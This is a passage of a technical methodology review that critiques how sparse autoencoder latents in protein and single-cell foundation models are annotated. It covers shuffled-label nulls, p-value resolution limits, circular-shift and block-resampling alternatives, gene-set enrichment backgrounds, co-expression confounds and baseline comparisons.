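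Strong geometric annotations can be more specific than database labels. Four latents in layer 4 share the InterPro label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but each is active on a different part of the domain. One responds to the middle of a helix-rich region, and another to the segments that connect two such regions. The classifier predicted all four with a PR-AUC above 0.65. Such a latent would have a low residue-level F1 for the domain because it covers only a small part of it, even though it marks that part accurately.

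### Retraining the classifier on shuffled labels

The main geometric test may be flawed. Setlur and colleagues trained the classifier once on the real activity, then shuffled the activity and scored the same predictions against the shuffled version. If the scored proteins include some from training, the classifier could have learned accidental details of their real activity that the shuffled copies lack, so the real data would score higher even if geometry were irrelevant.

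The stricter null retrains the classifier on every shuffled copy before scoring it. This takes far more computing, so it was run only on layer 4. The number of significant latents fell by about 0.3 percent, or roughly 30 of the 9,500. This kind of overfitting therefore explains very little of the coverage, at least in that layer.

Retraining doesn't fix the shuffle, which breaks up stretches of active residues. The classifier describes each residue with 44 numbers based on a window of 21 residues. The windows of two neighbours share 20 residues, so their numbers are nearly the same. Real activity often covers several neighbours in a row, and a classifier can learn such a stretch as one place in the protein and predict all of it. The shuffle moves residues one at a time, leaving most active residues among inactive neighbours with almost identical numbers, so even a retrained classifier has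 little to learn. A fair null would give the classifier stretches of the same length in the wrong places.

### What 100 shuffles can resolve

With 100 shuffles, no p-value can be below 1/101, so the correction accepts either none of the 10,240 latents or at least 2,028 of them (19.8 percent).

More generally, with $m$ latents and $n$ shuffles, a group of $k$ latents at the smallest possible p-value passes only if

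$$\frac{1}{n+1} \le 0.05\,\frac{k}{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k \ge \frac{m}{0.05\,(n+1)} .$$

More shuffles lower this minimum quickly.

| Shuffles | Smallest p-value | Latents that must reach it, out of 10,240 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 2,028 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 205 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 21 |
| 204,799 | 0.000005 | 1 |

Suppose an annotation method perfectly explains 500 latents and is unrelated to the other 9,740. All 500 reach the smallest possible p-value, and about 96 of the others reach it by chance. These 596 latents then have a q-value of 0.17, which is too high to count, so the method's coverage is zero. A method that explained 2,500 latents equally well would pass.

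When most latents pass, the correction loosens the threshold for each one. For geometry in layer 6, where coverage is 94.5 percent, a latent can count as annotated even if 3 of its 100 shuffled copies score as high as the real data. A latent's q-value therefore depends heavily on the other latents' results. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not validate the aggregate results and suggest higher-resolution tests as future work.

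These limits assume p-values of $(b+1)/(n+1)$, where $b$ of the $n$ shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one. Some analysts use $b/n$ instead, which gives a p-value of zero when every shuffled score is lower than the real one. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows how this can be misleading, using the example of an analyst who tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. About 30 genes will get a p-value of zero even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them, because zero passes every threshold. With 10,240 useless latents and 100 shuffles, about 101 latents will get a p-value of zero.

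Setlur and colleagues do not write out their formula, but they cite Phipson and Smyth for the shuffling procedure, so they probably used $(b+1)/(n+1)$. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains that the added 1 counts the unshuffled data as one of the permutations. The choice of formula hardly matters for the coverage reported here, because a hundred or so false zeros could not raise a low coverage to between 84 and 94 percent. It would matter a great deal for a method that matches only a few hundred latents.

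Using a formula for the null distribution avoids the lower limit that a finite number of shuffles puts on p-values. Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling of Intrinsically Disordered Protein Regions by Reinforcing Sparse Autoencoder Features*, looked for latents that are active more often in one set of protein sequences than in another. They calculated the expected count and its variance without shuffling, which let them require a false discovery rate below 0.001. With 100 shuffles, no latent could meet that requirement, even if every latent scored higher than all of its shuffled copies.

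### Labels and activity that come in runs

More shuffles would give finer p-values, but they would still be p-values for the wrong null if shuffling destroys structure that would be there even if the latent and the label were unrelated. Phipson and Smyth note that permutation tests assume independent and identically distributed observations under the null hypothesis. Residues in a protein are not independent, because a domain label covers one continuous stretch and a latent that is active on one residue is often active on the next.

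Take a protein with 300 residues, 60 of which form a labelled domain, and a latent that is active on 10 adjacent residues, all inside the domain. If the 10 active residues are scattered independently, the probability that all of them land in the domain is

$$\frac{\binom{60}{10}}{\binom{300}{10}} \approx 5 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about 5 in 100 million. Now suppose the 10 residues stay together and the whole block slides to a random position, wrapping around from the end of the protein to the start. Of the 300 possible starting points, 51 put the block entirely inside the domain, so the probability is 17 percent. The observation that looked nearly impossible is in fact unremarkable, because the block amounts to one lucky placement and not ten.

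Real tests pool many proteins, which can strengthen the evidence. If the block falls inside the domain in each of 10 unrelated proteins, randomly sliding the block would match this result with a probability of about 2 in 100 million, so the match is convincing under either null. The choice of null matters most for weak associations. For example, across 100 such proteins, an average of 2.5 of the 10 active residues might lie in the domain, where chance predicts 2.

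| Null | Standard deviation per protein | Excess, in standard errors | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residues shuffled one by one | 1.25 | 4.0 | 0.00003 |
| Block kept together | 3.86 | 1.3 | 0.10 |

The data are the same in both rows, but only the first is significant. Shuffling residues one by one is most likely to mislead when annotations are weak, as most of the geometric ones are. How much it inflated the coverage depends on how long the runs of active residues are. A latent that is active on isolated residues would lose little significance under a block-preserving null. But Setlur and colleagues show latents that follow whole helices and the connections between them, and in the seven proteins with experimental structures, the tested latents were active on 12 to 182 residues per protein. Runs of 10 or more are therefore probably common enough to matter. The roughly 2,900 latents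 with a PR-AUC of at least 0.3 should mostly remain significant under a stricter null, but it is hard to predict whether the weaker ones would.

### Keeping the runs together

The simplest repair is a circular shift, the sliding move from the example. For each protein, the analyst draws a random offset and moves the latent's entire activity pattern by that many residues. This preserves the runs and the gaps between them, except where the pattern wraps around the end, and changes only the alignment with the annotation. Using a separate offset for each protein gives more than enough combinations for 10,000 shuffles. The shift takes no more computing than the original shuffle, so the analyst could apply it to all three layers without retraining anything.

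Genomics researchers met this problem much earlier, when they began to test whether two kinds of genomic feature overlap more than expected. In *Subsampling Methods for Genomic Inference*, Bickel, Boley and colleagues (2010) criticized the usual practice of placing features at random positions, because real features form clumps and their density changes along the genome. They instead divide the sequence into fairly uniform segments. Within the segments, they pick two random blocks of equal length, lay the first feature from one block over the second feature from the other, and measure the overlap. Any overlap must be accidental because the features come from different places, though each keeps its natural clumps. Repeating this many times gives the null distribution, after a correction for the blocks being shorter than the full sequence.

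In a simulation by Bickel and colleagues with two uniform regions, the true standard error of the overlap was 0.012. Placing features at random gave an estimate of 0.0036, which would make any excess overlap look more than three times as significant as it was. Drawing blocks without dividing the sequence gave 0.017, which was too high because it counted the difference between the regions as random variation. Drawing blocks within estimated segments came closest, at 0.010.

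Bickel and colleagues also reanalysed a 2006 result from Redon and colleagues, who had reported that regions where people differ in the number of copies of their DNA overlap genes less often than expected. With blocks, the evidence for this disappeared, and the overlap was slightly higher than expected, by 1.25 standard errors. Bickel and colleagues did not call the original result wrong, because it depends on what "at random" means. They still found a strong association in one region of the genome, where DNA that evolution has conserved overlapped with experimental annotations outside exons more than expected, by over 9 standard errors. A similar test would probably leave strong annotation matches in proteins unaffected and eliminate many marginal ones.

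The block method does not transfer to proteins unchanged because it needs blocks much longer than a clump but much shorter than the sequence. Chromosomes are long enough for this, but a 300-residue protein with a 60-residue domain is not. Circular shifts suit single proteins better, while block resampling would suit the DNA models, whose latents and annotations also come in runs.

Circular shifts don't preserve where in the chain a latent tends to be active. This is a problem because some annotations also occur mostly in certain places, such as targeting peptides at the start of the chain. A latent that merely marks the start of every protein will therefore appear to match anything else found there. This is a realistic concern because 62 to 79 percent of latents had a significant link with position. One solution is to swap activity patterns between proteins of similar length. Each protein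 then gets a pattern with real runs in realistic places that is unrelated to its own annotation.

### Exchanging labels between families

The proteins whose patterns are swapped should come from different families. Proteins in the same family tend to have the same domains in the same places, so swapping their patterns would preserve much of the real match and make the null too strict.

Related proteins cause the opposite error in tests on whole proteins. For their protein-level method, Setlur and colleagues shuffled each latent's highest activations across proteins, which treats the proteins as independent. Suppose a sample has 10 families of 10 proteins each, and every protein in two of the families carries a label. A latent is active on all 10 proteins in one labeled family and on no others. If the analyst shuffles single proteins, the chance that all 10 active ones carry the label is about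 1 in 100 million. If the analyst shuffles whole families, the chance is 2 in 10, because the latent is active on only one family and two of the 10 families carry the label.

Setlur and colleagues limited this problem by grouping sequences at 30 percent identity. But distant members of a family can be less similar than that, so a sample may still contain many relatives. Shuffling whole InterPro families would test this directly. It would also be useful for the enrichment formula that Liu and colleagues used, which treats every sequence as an independent draw.

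### Comparing with other latents from the same SAE

Another way to keep realistic runs is to compare the annotation with the unshuffled activity of other latents. Real latents have natural runs, positional preferences and a bias towards certain families. If an annotation fits one latent much better than it fits others that are active about as often, these general properties can't explain the match.

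Setlur and colleagues used such controls to test how latents affect ESM-2's predicted contacts, which are pairs of residues predicted to be close together in the folded protein. They set one layer-4 latent at a time to zero, ran the rest of the model and measured how the geometry of the contact map changed. They tested 200 latents on 947 proteins and compared each with control latents of similar sparsity but a different geometric pattern. For a significant proportion of the 200, setting the latent to zero shifted its linked geometric measure more than setting the controls to zero did.

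The controls are necessary because removing any active latent disturbs the model and changes some predicted contacts. But latents that are active equally often can differ greatly in how strongly they are active, and zeroing a strongly active latent removes more of the activation vector. Also matching the size of the removed part would rule out that the chosen latents just cause larger disturbances.

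Liu and colleagues compared groups of latents. They studied disordered regions, the parts of proteins that have no fixed structure, using a language model trained on 54 million of them and an SAE with 16,384 latents. For each of six compartments of the human cell, they selected the 30 latents most enriched in disordered regions from that compartment's proteins. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to generate sequences that activate all 30. A separate program, ProtGPS, predicted how strongly the new sequences would associate with the compartment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

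One control repeated the training with 30 latents drawn at random from the rest of the SAE, with three draws for each compartment. Another control scrambled the order of the residues in the sequences from the enriched latents, which keeps the composition but destroys any pattern.

| ProtGPS score | Original model | Random 30 (± standard deviation) | Enriched 30 | Enriched 30, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
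| Nucleolus | 0.14 | 0.17 ± 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Chromosome | 0.26 | 0.22 ± 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Nuclear speckle | 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Stress granule | 0.05 | 0.05 ± 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| P-body | 0.17 | 0.27 ± 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Nuclear pore complex | 0.08 | 0.15 ± 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The enriched latents did much better than random ones for five of the six compartments. For P-bodies, which are clusters of RNA and protein, they did worse than both the random latents and the original model. The random scores for P-bodies also varied widely, with a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.40 across three draws. Since scores range from 0 to 1, one of the three must have been about 0.7, so one random set of 30 latents produced sequences that looked strongly associated with P-bodies. Three draws are too few to tell how often that happens.

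The random latents were not matched to the enriched ones for activation frequency. An enriched latent had to be active in at least 5 percent of the compartment's sequences, while a random one could be very rare. After training on random latents for a compartment, sequences activated 55 to 61 percent of their targets, compared with 93 to 99 percent for the enriched latents of every compartment except P-bodies. Part of the difference in scores could therefore come from rare latents being harder to activate. Drawing random latents with the same frequencies as the enriched ones would rule this out.

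Amino-acid composition also affects the score. Scrambled sequences for the nucleolus still scored 0.50, so composition alone accounts for about two fifths of the improvement from 0.14 to 0.99. For stress granules and P-bodies, scrambling raised the score, which suggests that the enriched latents' patterns did not help there. A stricter control would use random latents that favour the same amino acids as the enriched ones.

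The scores may also favour the enriched latents because Liu and colleagues selected them using regions from the same human proteins on which ProtGPS was trained. They checked the enriched designs with DeepLoc, an independent program that predicts broad locations such as nucleus or cytoplasm, and the results mostly agreed. Also scoring the sequences from random latents with DeepLoc would show whether the enriched latents' advantage remains with a program that did not share their data.

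## Single-cell features tested for gene-set enrichment

Genes in a cell, like residues in a protein, do not vary independently. Genes that work together tend to be active in the same cells, so a list of co-expressed genes will often look like a pathway. Researchers who study single-cell models usually label latents by testing gene lists for pathway enrichment, but few have measured how many labels co-expression alone would produce.

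The largest study of this kind is Kendiukhov's atlas of March 2026, which covers 82,525 latents from the 18 layers of Geneformer and 24,527 from the 12 layers of scGPT. The Geneformer activations come from 2,000 cells of K562, a leukaemia cell line, and the scGPT activations from 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells.

### From twenty genes to a label

For each latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and compared them with gene sets from five databases. Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome group genes by process or pathway, STRING lists protein interactions, and TRRUST lists the targets of transcription factors. He used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of an overlap at least as large as the observed one if the 20 genes were a random draw. With $N$ genes in the background, $K$ of them in the set and $k$ hits among the 20, the p-value is

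$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(20,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{20-i}}{\binom{N}{20}} .$$

A latent counts as annotated if at least one gene set remains significant at a false discovery rate of 5 percent. By this standard, 52.4 percent of Geneformer's latents and 31.0 percent of scGPT's are annotated.

Most annotated latents have several labels. The 43,241 annotated latents in Geneformer have 336,067 matches to gene sets, almost 8 each. Gene Ontology and Reactome supply 89 percent of these matches. Both databases contain many overlapping sets, so a single cluster of cell-division genes can match "mitosis", "cell cycle" and "chromosome segregation". This overlap inflates the number of matches but not the share of latents that are annotated.

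That share depends on how Kendiukhov grouped the p-values for the correction, which his methods section doesn't specify. If he corrected each latent's p-values separately and the 20 genes were random, at most 5 percent of latents would get a label with one correction across all five databases, and up to about 23 percent with a separate correction for each database. Both figures are well below 52.4 percent, so the top genes are clearly not a random draw from the background, but that would also be true if the background were wrong.

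### Why the background matters

A gene that never appears in a model's input can't be among a latent's top genes, so it doesn't belong in the enrichment test's background. Kendiukhov does not state which background he used. Geneformer's input for each K562 cell contained about 2,028 genes, the ones that ranked highest relative to their usual expression. The right background is every gene that was in the input for at least one cell. That could be several thousand genes, but it excludes genes that K562 never expresses.

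Suppose a set has 200 genes in a background of 10,000, and that 150 of them are among the 2,000 genes the cells express. These are the p-values for the same overlap under each background:

| Hits among 20 genes | 200 of 10,000 | 150 of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0006 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.00004 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 0.000002 | 0.003 |
| 8 | below 0.00000001 | 0.00005 |

Four hits look impressive with the large background, where an average of 0.4 is expected by chance, but unremarkable with the small one, where the average is 1.5. If an analyst tests 1,000 sets, the best one needs a p-value of about 0.00005 to pass the correction on its own, which takes five hits with the large background and eight with the small one.

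The gap arises because the set is over-represented among expressed genes. If only 40 of its 200 genes were among the 2,000 expressed ones, its share would be 2 percent in both backgrounds, and four hits would give a p-value of about 0.0005 in the smaller background. A background that is too large therefore mostly favours processes that are especially active in the cells. In a fast-dividing cell line, these are likely to include translation, DNA replication and the cell cycle, all of which Kendiukhov found prominently in Geneformer's early layers. These labels may still be correct, but a correct background matters most for them.

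In *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026) compared gene activity in leukaemia cells with and without a drug. They found 207 significant pathways when the background was detected genes and 601 more when it was all annotated genes, so about three quarters of the results from the larger background were false positives. They also cite a 2022 survey in which 95 percent of articles that used enrichment tests described the background insufficiently.

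The effect on the atlas could be smaller. Bora and colleagues recommend lists of 700 to 900 genes because a short list seldom overlaps enough with a pathway to reach significance. With only 20 genes, a latent gets a label only if a fairly large share of them belong to the same pathway, and many lists may overlap enough to pass with either background. Kendiukhov has released his latents and code, so anyone could repeat the tests with the correct background without running Geneformer again.

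Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT has fewer annotated latents than Geneformer because its continuous input spreads information more evenly. The background gene set may also contribute to this difference. He analysed Geneformer on one cell line and scGPT on three tissues, which together express a wider range of genes, so an overly large background would distort the test more for Geneformer.

### Pathways without a model

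Correcting the background would still leave the problem of co-expression. When a cell divides, it switches on dozens of genes together. If an analyst picks one of these genes and lists the 19 most correlated with it, using only a table of gene activity, the list will probably have a significant match for the cell cycle.

Biologists have long used gene-set enrichment to guess what genes do. *Functional Annotation and Identification of Candidate Disease Genes by Computational Analysis* describes annotating genes, without a neural network, from groups that are co-expressed in normal tissues. As a control, the researchers randomized the gene names 100 times. At the setting they chose, the randomized groups produced less than 1 percent as many annotations as the real groups.

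Kendiukhov reports no permuted-gene control for his annotation rates, but this result suggests that such a control would be too easy to beat. Plain correlations beat it by a factor of 100, so latents could beat it too even if Geneformer had learned nothing beyond correlations.

Co-expression also produces false labels. *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment* tested gene sets against random patterns across the brain. The set "zymogen activation" was significant for 0.07 percent of the random patterns, while "regulation of dendritic spine morphogenesis", a set of the same size, was significant for 13 percent. The genes in the second set are strongly co-expressed, so when one happens to correlate with a random pattern, many of the others do too. Fisher's test treats these correlations as independent evidence, much as shuffling residues one by one treats a run of active residues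 as many independent chance placements.

The average inflation can be modest. *A Comparison of Gene Set Analysis Methods* permuted the sample labels in 42 datasets, which removes real differences between groups but keeps the correlations between genes. Over-representation tests, which include Fisher's test, then called about 2.5 percent of sets significant at a threshold of 1 percent. Inflation of this size would not explain a rate of 52.4 percent. However, permuted labels are not expected to follow co-expressed genes, whereas an SAE learns directions that explain the variation in a model's activations. If those activations reflect which genes are active together, the latents will too. The biological labels assigned to the latents are then correct, but simple correlations between genes could have supplied them.

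In immune cells from blood, enrichment tests can return specific-looking labels even when there is no real difference between the groups. *No evidence for differential gene expression in major depressive disorder PBMCs* includes 50 comparisons between people randomly assigned to be cases or controls. The researchers took the 50 genes that looked most significant on average and tested them against a background of genes expressed in these cells. Nine gene sets were significant, all related to immunity, and the top three included "response to virus" and "type I interferon signaling pathway". This happened even with the correct background because some immune genes vary so much that they often rank among the most significant.

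### Nulls matched on expression or co-expression

One remedy is to compare a latent's genes with other genes that are similarly active. The analyst replaces each gene in the list with a random one that has about the same average expression and appears in about the same share of cells, then reruns the Fisher tests. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often random lists with this expression profile get a label. *An end to end workflow for differential gene expression using Affymetrix microarrays* instead matches the background, selecting genes with similar expression before applying Fisher's test.

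Matching on expression prevents a latent from getting a label just because it responds to highly expressed genes. But it breaks up the co-expression between genes, so a second null has to restore it. The analyst could pick a random gene, add its 19 closest neighbours by correlation and annotate this set exactly like a latent's top genes. Doing this for 4,608 starting genes would give a rate to compare with one layer of Geneformer. Geneformer's 52.4 percent would be unremarkable if 50 percent of these neighbourhoods had a label, but if only 15 percent did, the latents would be grouping genes better than correlation does.

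The neighbourhoods should be about as tightly correlated as the latents' gene lists. A list built from the closest neighbours may be more coherent than any latent's list, which could make the null too strict. The choice of cells also matters, because Geneformer was trained on about 30 million cells of many types and could group genes that are co-expressed in liver but not in K562. A null based only on K562 would make this grouping look like more than co-expression. A second null built from a broad range of tissues would avoid that mistake.

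Kendiukhov does not report results for an untrained Geneformer, which would be a different control. The untrained model's random embeddings give related genes unrelated vectors, so detectors of single genes would not group related genes into pathways. But the input still includes each gene's rank within the cell, and the untrained model passes this on. A latent that responds to high ranks would have top genes that K562 expresses unusually strongly, and these may well match a few gene sets. The untrained model's rate would therefore probably be below 52.4 percent but above zero.

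Annotation rates in Geneformer are highest after the first layer, at 58.6 percent, fall to 45.4 percent in the ninth and then partly recover. Kendiukhov interprets this U shape as a move from molecular processes to more abstract representations. A simpler explanation for the high initial rate is that the model's learned gene embeddings already place related genes close together, so an SAE can find pathways before the model has done much processing of the cell. Clustering the embeddings and testing each cluster for gene-set enrichment would show how many annotations the embeddings provide on their own.

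### The comparison with singular value decomposition

Kendiukhov's main baseline is singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for finding the directions along which activations vary most. He took the top 50 axes in each layer of Geneformer and counted a latent as aligned if its decoder column had a cosine above 0.7 with any of them. Of the 82,525 latents, 189 met this threshold. He concludes that the other 99.8 percent are invisible to SVD and that Geneformer relies on massive superposition.

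Almost any set of directions would give a similar figure. In 1,152 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with a given axis and about 0.07 with the closest of 50 axes, so essentially none would reach 0.7. A random dictionary would therefore appear about 100 percent invisible to SVD.

Even a dictionary designed to follow the SVD axes could not have a much lower share of invisible latents. If latents are close to orthogonal, as Kendiukhov reports, at most two of them can have a cosine above 0.7 with the same axis, because the squared cosines of orthogonal directions with any one axis add up to at most 1. Fifty axes can then align with at most 100 of the 4,608 latents in a layer, so at least 97.8 percent would count as invisible whatever the model had learned. The first layer has 41 aligned latents, a sizeable share of the possible 100.

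A latent can also lie entirely within the span of the top axes without aligning with any one of them. An equal mix of three axes has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so Kendiukhov's threshold would classify it as invisible even though SVD captures it completely. Measuring how much of each decoder column lies within the span of all 50 axes would avoid this problem.

The atlas also describes Geneformer as packing at least 82,525 concepts into 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70, but that total combines 18 layers, each with its own activation space. Kendiukhov set the ratio within each layer to 4 when he chose the size of the SAE. An SAE with twice as many latents would double the ratio without any change in Geneformer.

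Only 14.3 percent of aligned latents are annotated, compared with 52.5 percent of the rest. This suggests that the directions of greatest variance are not the ones that best match pathways, though the lower figure comes from only 27 annotated latents. A more useful comparison would run the gene-set tests on the SVD axes themselves. SVD is also a fairly weak baseline, because its axes must be orthogonal and ordered by variance, which tends to mix several biological processes on one axis.

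### Raw dimensions on AIDO.Cell

The atlas lacks a comparison with raw dimensions, but one exists for another single-cell model, AIDO.Cell. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports significant Gene Ontology labels for about 64 percent of SAE latents and about 34 percent of raw activations in layer 12. According to a project log by Yanovsky (2026), *Dissecting AIDO.Cell*, the SAE has 5,120 latents, eight times the number of raw dimensions, and was trained on PBMC3K, a small dataset of blood immune cells.

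These are shares rather than totals, so having more latents does not automatically favour the SAE. Near-duplicates could still raise the share if well-annotated latents have more copies than others. A post in the log, *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026), reports that 93 percent of latent pairs share no top genes, but this is little evidence about duplicates. Two random lists of 25 genes from 10,000 would share none 94 percent of the time, and even if every latent had 50 near-copies, they would make up only about 1 percent of pairs.

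The length of the gene lists could also affect the comparison. Yanovsky set it separately for each unit with the participation ratio. If $F_{ij}$ is the average activation of unit $i$ on gene $j$, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR}_i = \frac{\left(\sum_j F_{ij}^2\right)^2}{\sum_j F_{ij}^4} .$$

A unit that is equally active on 10 genes and silent on the rest has a ratio of 10, so it gets a list of 10 genes. The median latent gets about 25 genes. Raw dimensions are rarely close to zero, so their lists are probably much longer, and long lists favour broad terms over specific ones. Using lists of the same length for both kinds of unit would show how much of the gap depends on list length.

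Yanovsky also scored the labels for specificity, with narrow Gene Ontology terms scoring higher than general ones. SAE latents scored higher than raw dimensions, but independent component analysis (ICA) did about as well as the SAE. ICA is an older method that looks for directions whose activity is statistically independent, and in its standard form it can't find more directions than the model has dimensions. The SAE's advantage over raw dimensions in specificity therefore doesn't require an overcomplete dictionary. Yanovsky draws the same lesson about the choice of baseline, but doesn't report an annotation rate for ICA that could be compared directly with the 64 percent.

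Several of Yanovsky's example latents have immune labels, including "type I interferon signalling" and "viral defence". The study of blood cells in depression obtained very similar labels from random comparisons. The AIDO.Cell latents may be more meaningful, since amplifying and suppressing the viral-defence latent changed predicted gene expression in opposite directions. But a latent that follows the most variable genes in blood cells would get the same label, and the SAE was trained only on these cells. Comparing the latent's genes with equally variable ones, and repeating the analysis on another tissue, would help distinguish the two explanations.

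### Expert judgement and counterfactual cells

Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, compared latents with raw dimensions in scGPT and in scVI, a smaller model with 50 dimensions. They chose genes more carefully than by taking those with the highest activation. They found the 10 cells that activate a latent most and, for each, the three most similar cells in which the latent is off. They then replaced one gene's expression at a time with its value from a similar cell and measured how much the latent's activation fell.

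This removes genes that accompany the ones driving a latent but don't affect it themselves. Suppose genes A and B rise together in T cells, but only A affects the latent. A list based on expression would include both, but this method leaves out B because replacing its value doesn't change the latent. Co-expression can still affect the results, because a latent can depend on many co-expressed genes at once, and its gene list will then match a pathway for the reason already described.

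An immunologist who did not know which units were latents judged 20 latents and 20 raw dimensions from each model, and found the latents more interpretable. Pathway tests gave the same result. With samples this small, though, a split of 12 interpretable latents to 5 interpretable raw dimensions would give a p-value of about 0.05. Claye and colleagues also count a pathway with an uncorrected p-value below 0.005 as a weak annotation, which is easy to reach by chance when testing many pathways. Their stronger category, with a threshold of 0.00005, is more convincing.

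Nearly half of the latents had no interpretation from either the expert or the pathway tests. Gene Ontology processes include on average only 3.6 of the 1,200 genes given to scGPT in this study, so a latent could correspond to a real process and still have too few genes for a significant match. A low annotation rate is therefore weak evidence about a model, as is a high one.

The latents did not carry more information than the raw dimensions either. Classifiers identified cell types with an accuracy of 0.86 from latents and 0.87 from raw dimensions, and cell-cycle phases with accuracies of 0.49 and 0.48, respectively. As with the protein probes, the SAE mainly made the information easier to read in single units.

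Some sparse autoencoder features may capture technical signals rather than biology. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports both kinds of signal in scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. They appear "even in pre-trained models", meaning models that have not been fine-tuned, not models with random weights. A technical feature can still get a biological label. For example, damaged cells often lose much of their other RNA but keep their mitochondrial RNA, so a feature that tracks poor sample quality could match "mitochondrial respiration".

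In one part of *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2025) simulated gene expression from known variables instead of using database labels. This makes it possible to test whether an SAE recovers those variables, even if no pathway database covers them.

### Interventions on annotated latents

Kendiukhov also tested whether annotated latents affect Geneformer's output. He zeroed 50 of them in layer 11, one at a time, and compared the output change at genes in each latent's annotated set with the change at all other genes. The median ratio of the two changes was 2.36, and the ratio exceeded 2 for 30 of the 50 latents.

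Part of this ratio follows from how Kendiukhov chose the genes. A latent gets its label because its most active genes belong to a set, and zeroing it has its most direct effect at the positions where it was active, so even a latent with an arbitrary group of top genes would affect those genes more than others. Comparing the annotated genes with unannotated ones on which the latent is equally active would remove this circularity. In scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98, which indicates no specificity, but Kendiukhov had to replace the real expression values with a constant, so this result is hard to interpret.

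A later paper, Kendiukhov's *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (2026), has better controls. Kendiukhov zeroed individual latents and recorded which latents in later layers changed. Depending on the model and cells, 50.9 to 68.5 percent of the resulting connections linked latents that shared a label. To estimate the percentage expected by chance, he shuffled labels among latents in the same layer, keeping the number of labels per latent fixed, and got 8.5 to 23.4 percent.

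The first set of starting latents had unusually rich annotations, and 52.4 percent of their connections shared a label. Kendiukhov also made two random draws of 20 qualifying latents in the same model and cells, and the proportion of connections sharing a label fell to 21.5 and 26.3 percent. Both were still 2.5 to 3.1 times the rate after shuffling, but the drop shows that choosing well-annotated latents accounted for much of the original result.

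Shuffled labels also don't control for shared genes. A latent in an early layer and one in a later layer may both be active on ribosomal genes because each layer passes its activations to the next. They will be connected and share a label even if the model does no further computation on ribosomal genes. A stricter null would use unconnected pairs of latents whose top genes are equally similar.

Kendiukhov checked whether connection strength followed the co-expression of the latents' top genes, and co-expression explained only about 1 percent of the variance. So connection strength isn't just a measure of co-expression. But the check doesn't show where the labels come from, because two latents could each have a label based on co-expressed genes even if the strength of their connection depended on something else.

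### Gene-level baselines for attention

The strongest evidence for simple baselines in single-cell models concerns attention rather than SAEs. Researchers had used attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov (2026) tested this in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* using CRISPRi, which reduces the activity of a chosen gene. For each targeted gene, he used its attention scores with all other genes to predict which of them would change.

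He compared attention with the correlation between the two genes and with three properties of the second gene alone: its average expression, its variance and the share of cells in which it is not detected. These three properties contain no information about which gene the experimenters reduced. The scores are AUCs.

| Predictor | K562 | RPE1, non-cancerous retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the second gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
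| Attention in Geneformer | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |

A single fixed ranking of genes by variance predicted the effects of reducing the expression of hundreds of genes better than scores specific to each gene pair. This makes sense if the same variable genes respond to many kinds of disturbance. Measurement noise may also explain some of the advantage, because a noisy gene is more likely to cross a threshold for change by chance.

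To test whether attention added anything to the simple gene properties, Kendiukhov combined them in one classifier and tested it on 559,720 pairs from K562. The three gene properties alone scored 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004. In RPE1 cells, attention clearly beat correlation, but variance beat both. If the comparison had included only attention and correlation, the result would have looked like evidence of regulatory knowledge.

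The attention heads that best matched known regulation also mattered little for these predictions, so agreement with a database was a poor guide to which parts of the model the predictions depended on. Removing the top 50 of 324 heads lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not significant, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697.

The same approach would suit SAE latents. An analyst could use a gene's average expression, variance and detection rate to predict whether it is among a latent's top 20, then look for pathways among the top genes that these properties don't predict. A few fixed rankings can't reproduce thousands of different gene lists, so many latents would probably keep their labels. The latents that lost their labels would be those that mainly track how active or variable genes are.

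### Labels and regulation

Kendiukhov's atlas includes a test that pathway labels can't pass through co-expression alone. Using the same CRISPRi data, he checked whether the latents that responded to reduced activity of each of 48 transcription factors were enriched for that factor's known targets. They were for only 3 of the 48, although 92 of the 100 genes in the wider test changed at least one latent. If he tested each factor at the 5 percent level, chance alone would produce about 2. SAEs trained on more tissues raised the number to 5, none of them among the original 3. The test is not very sensitive, because each reduced gene changed only 2.5 latents on average and TRRUST lists only some of the true targets. Still, the result suggests that a latent can match a pathway without representing what controls its genes. Yanovsky tested one factor, TBX21, in AIDO.Cell and similarly found no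 sign of the direction of regulation from the factor to its targets.
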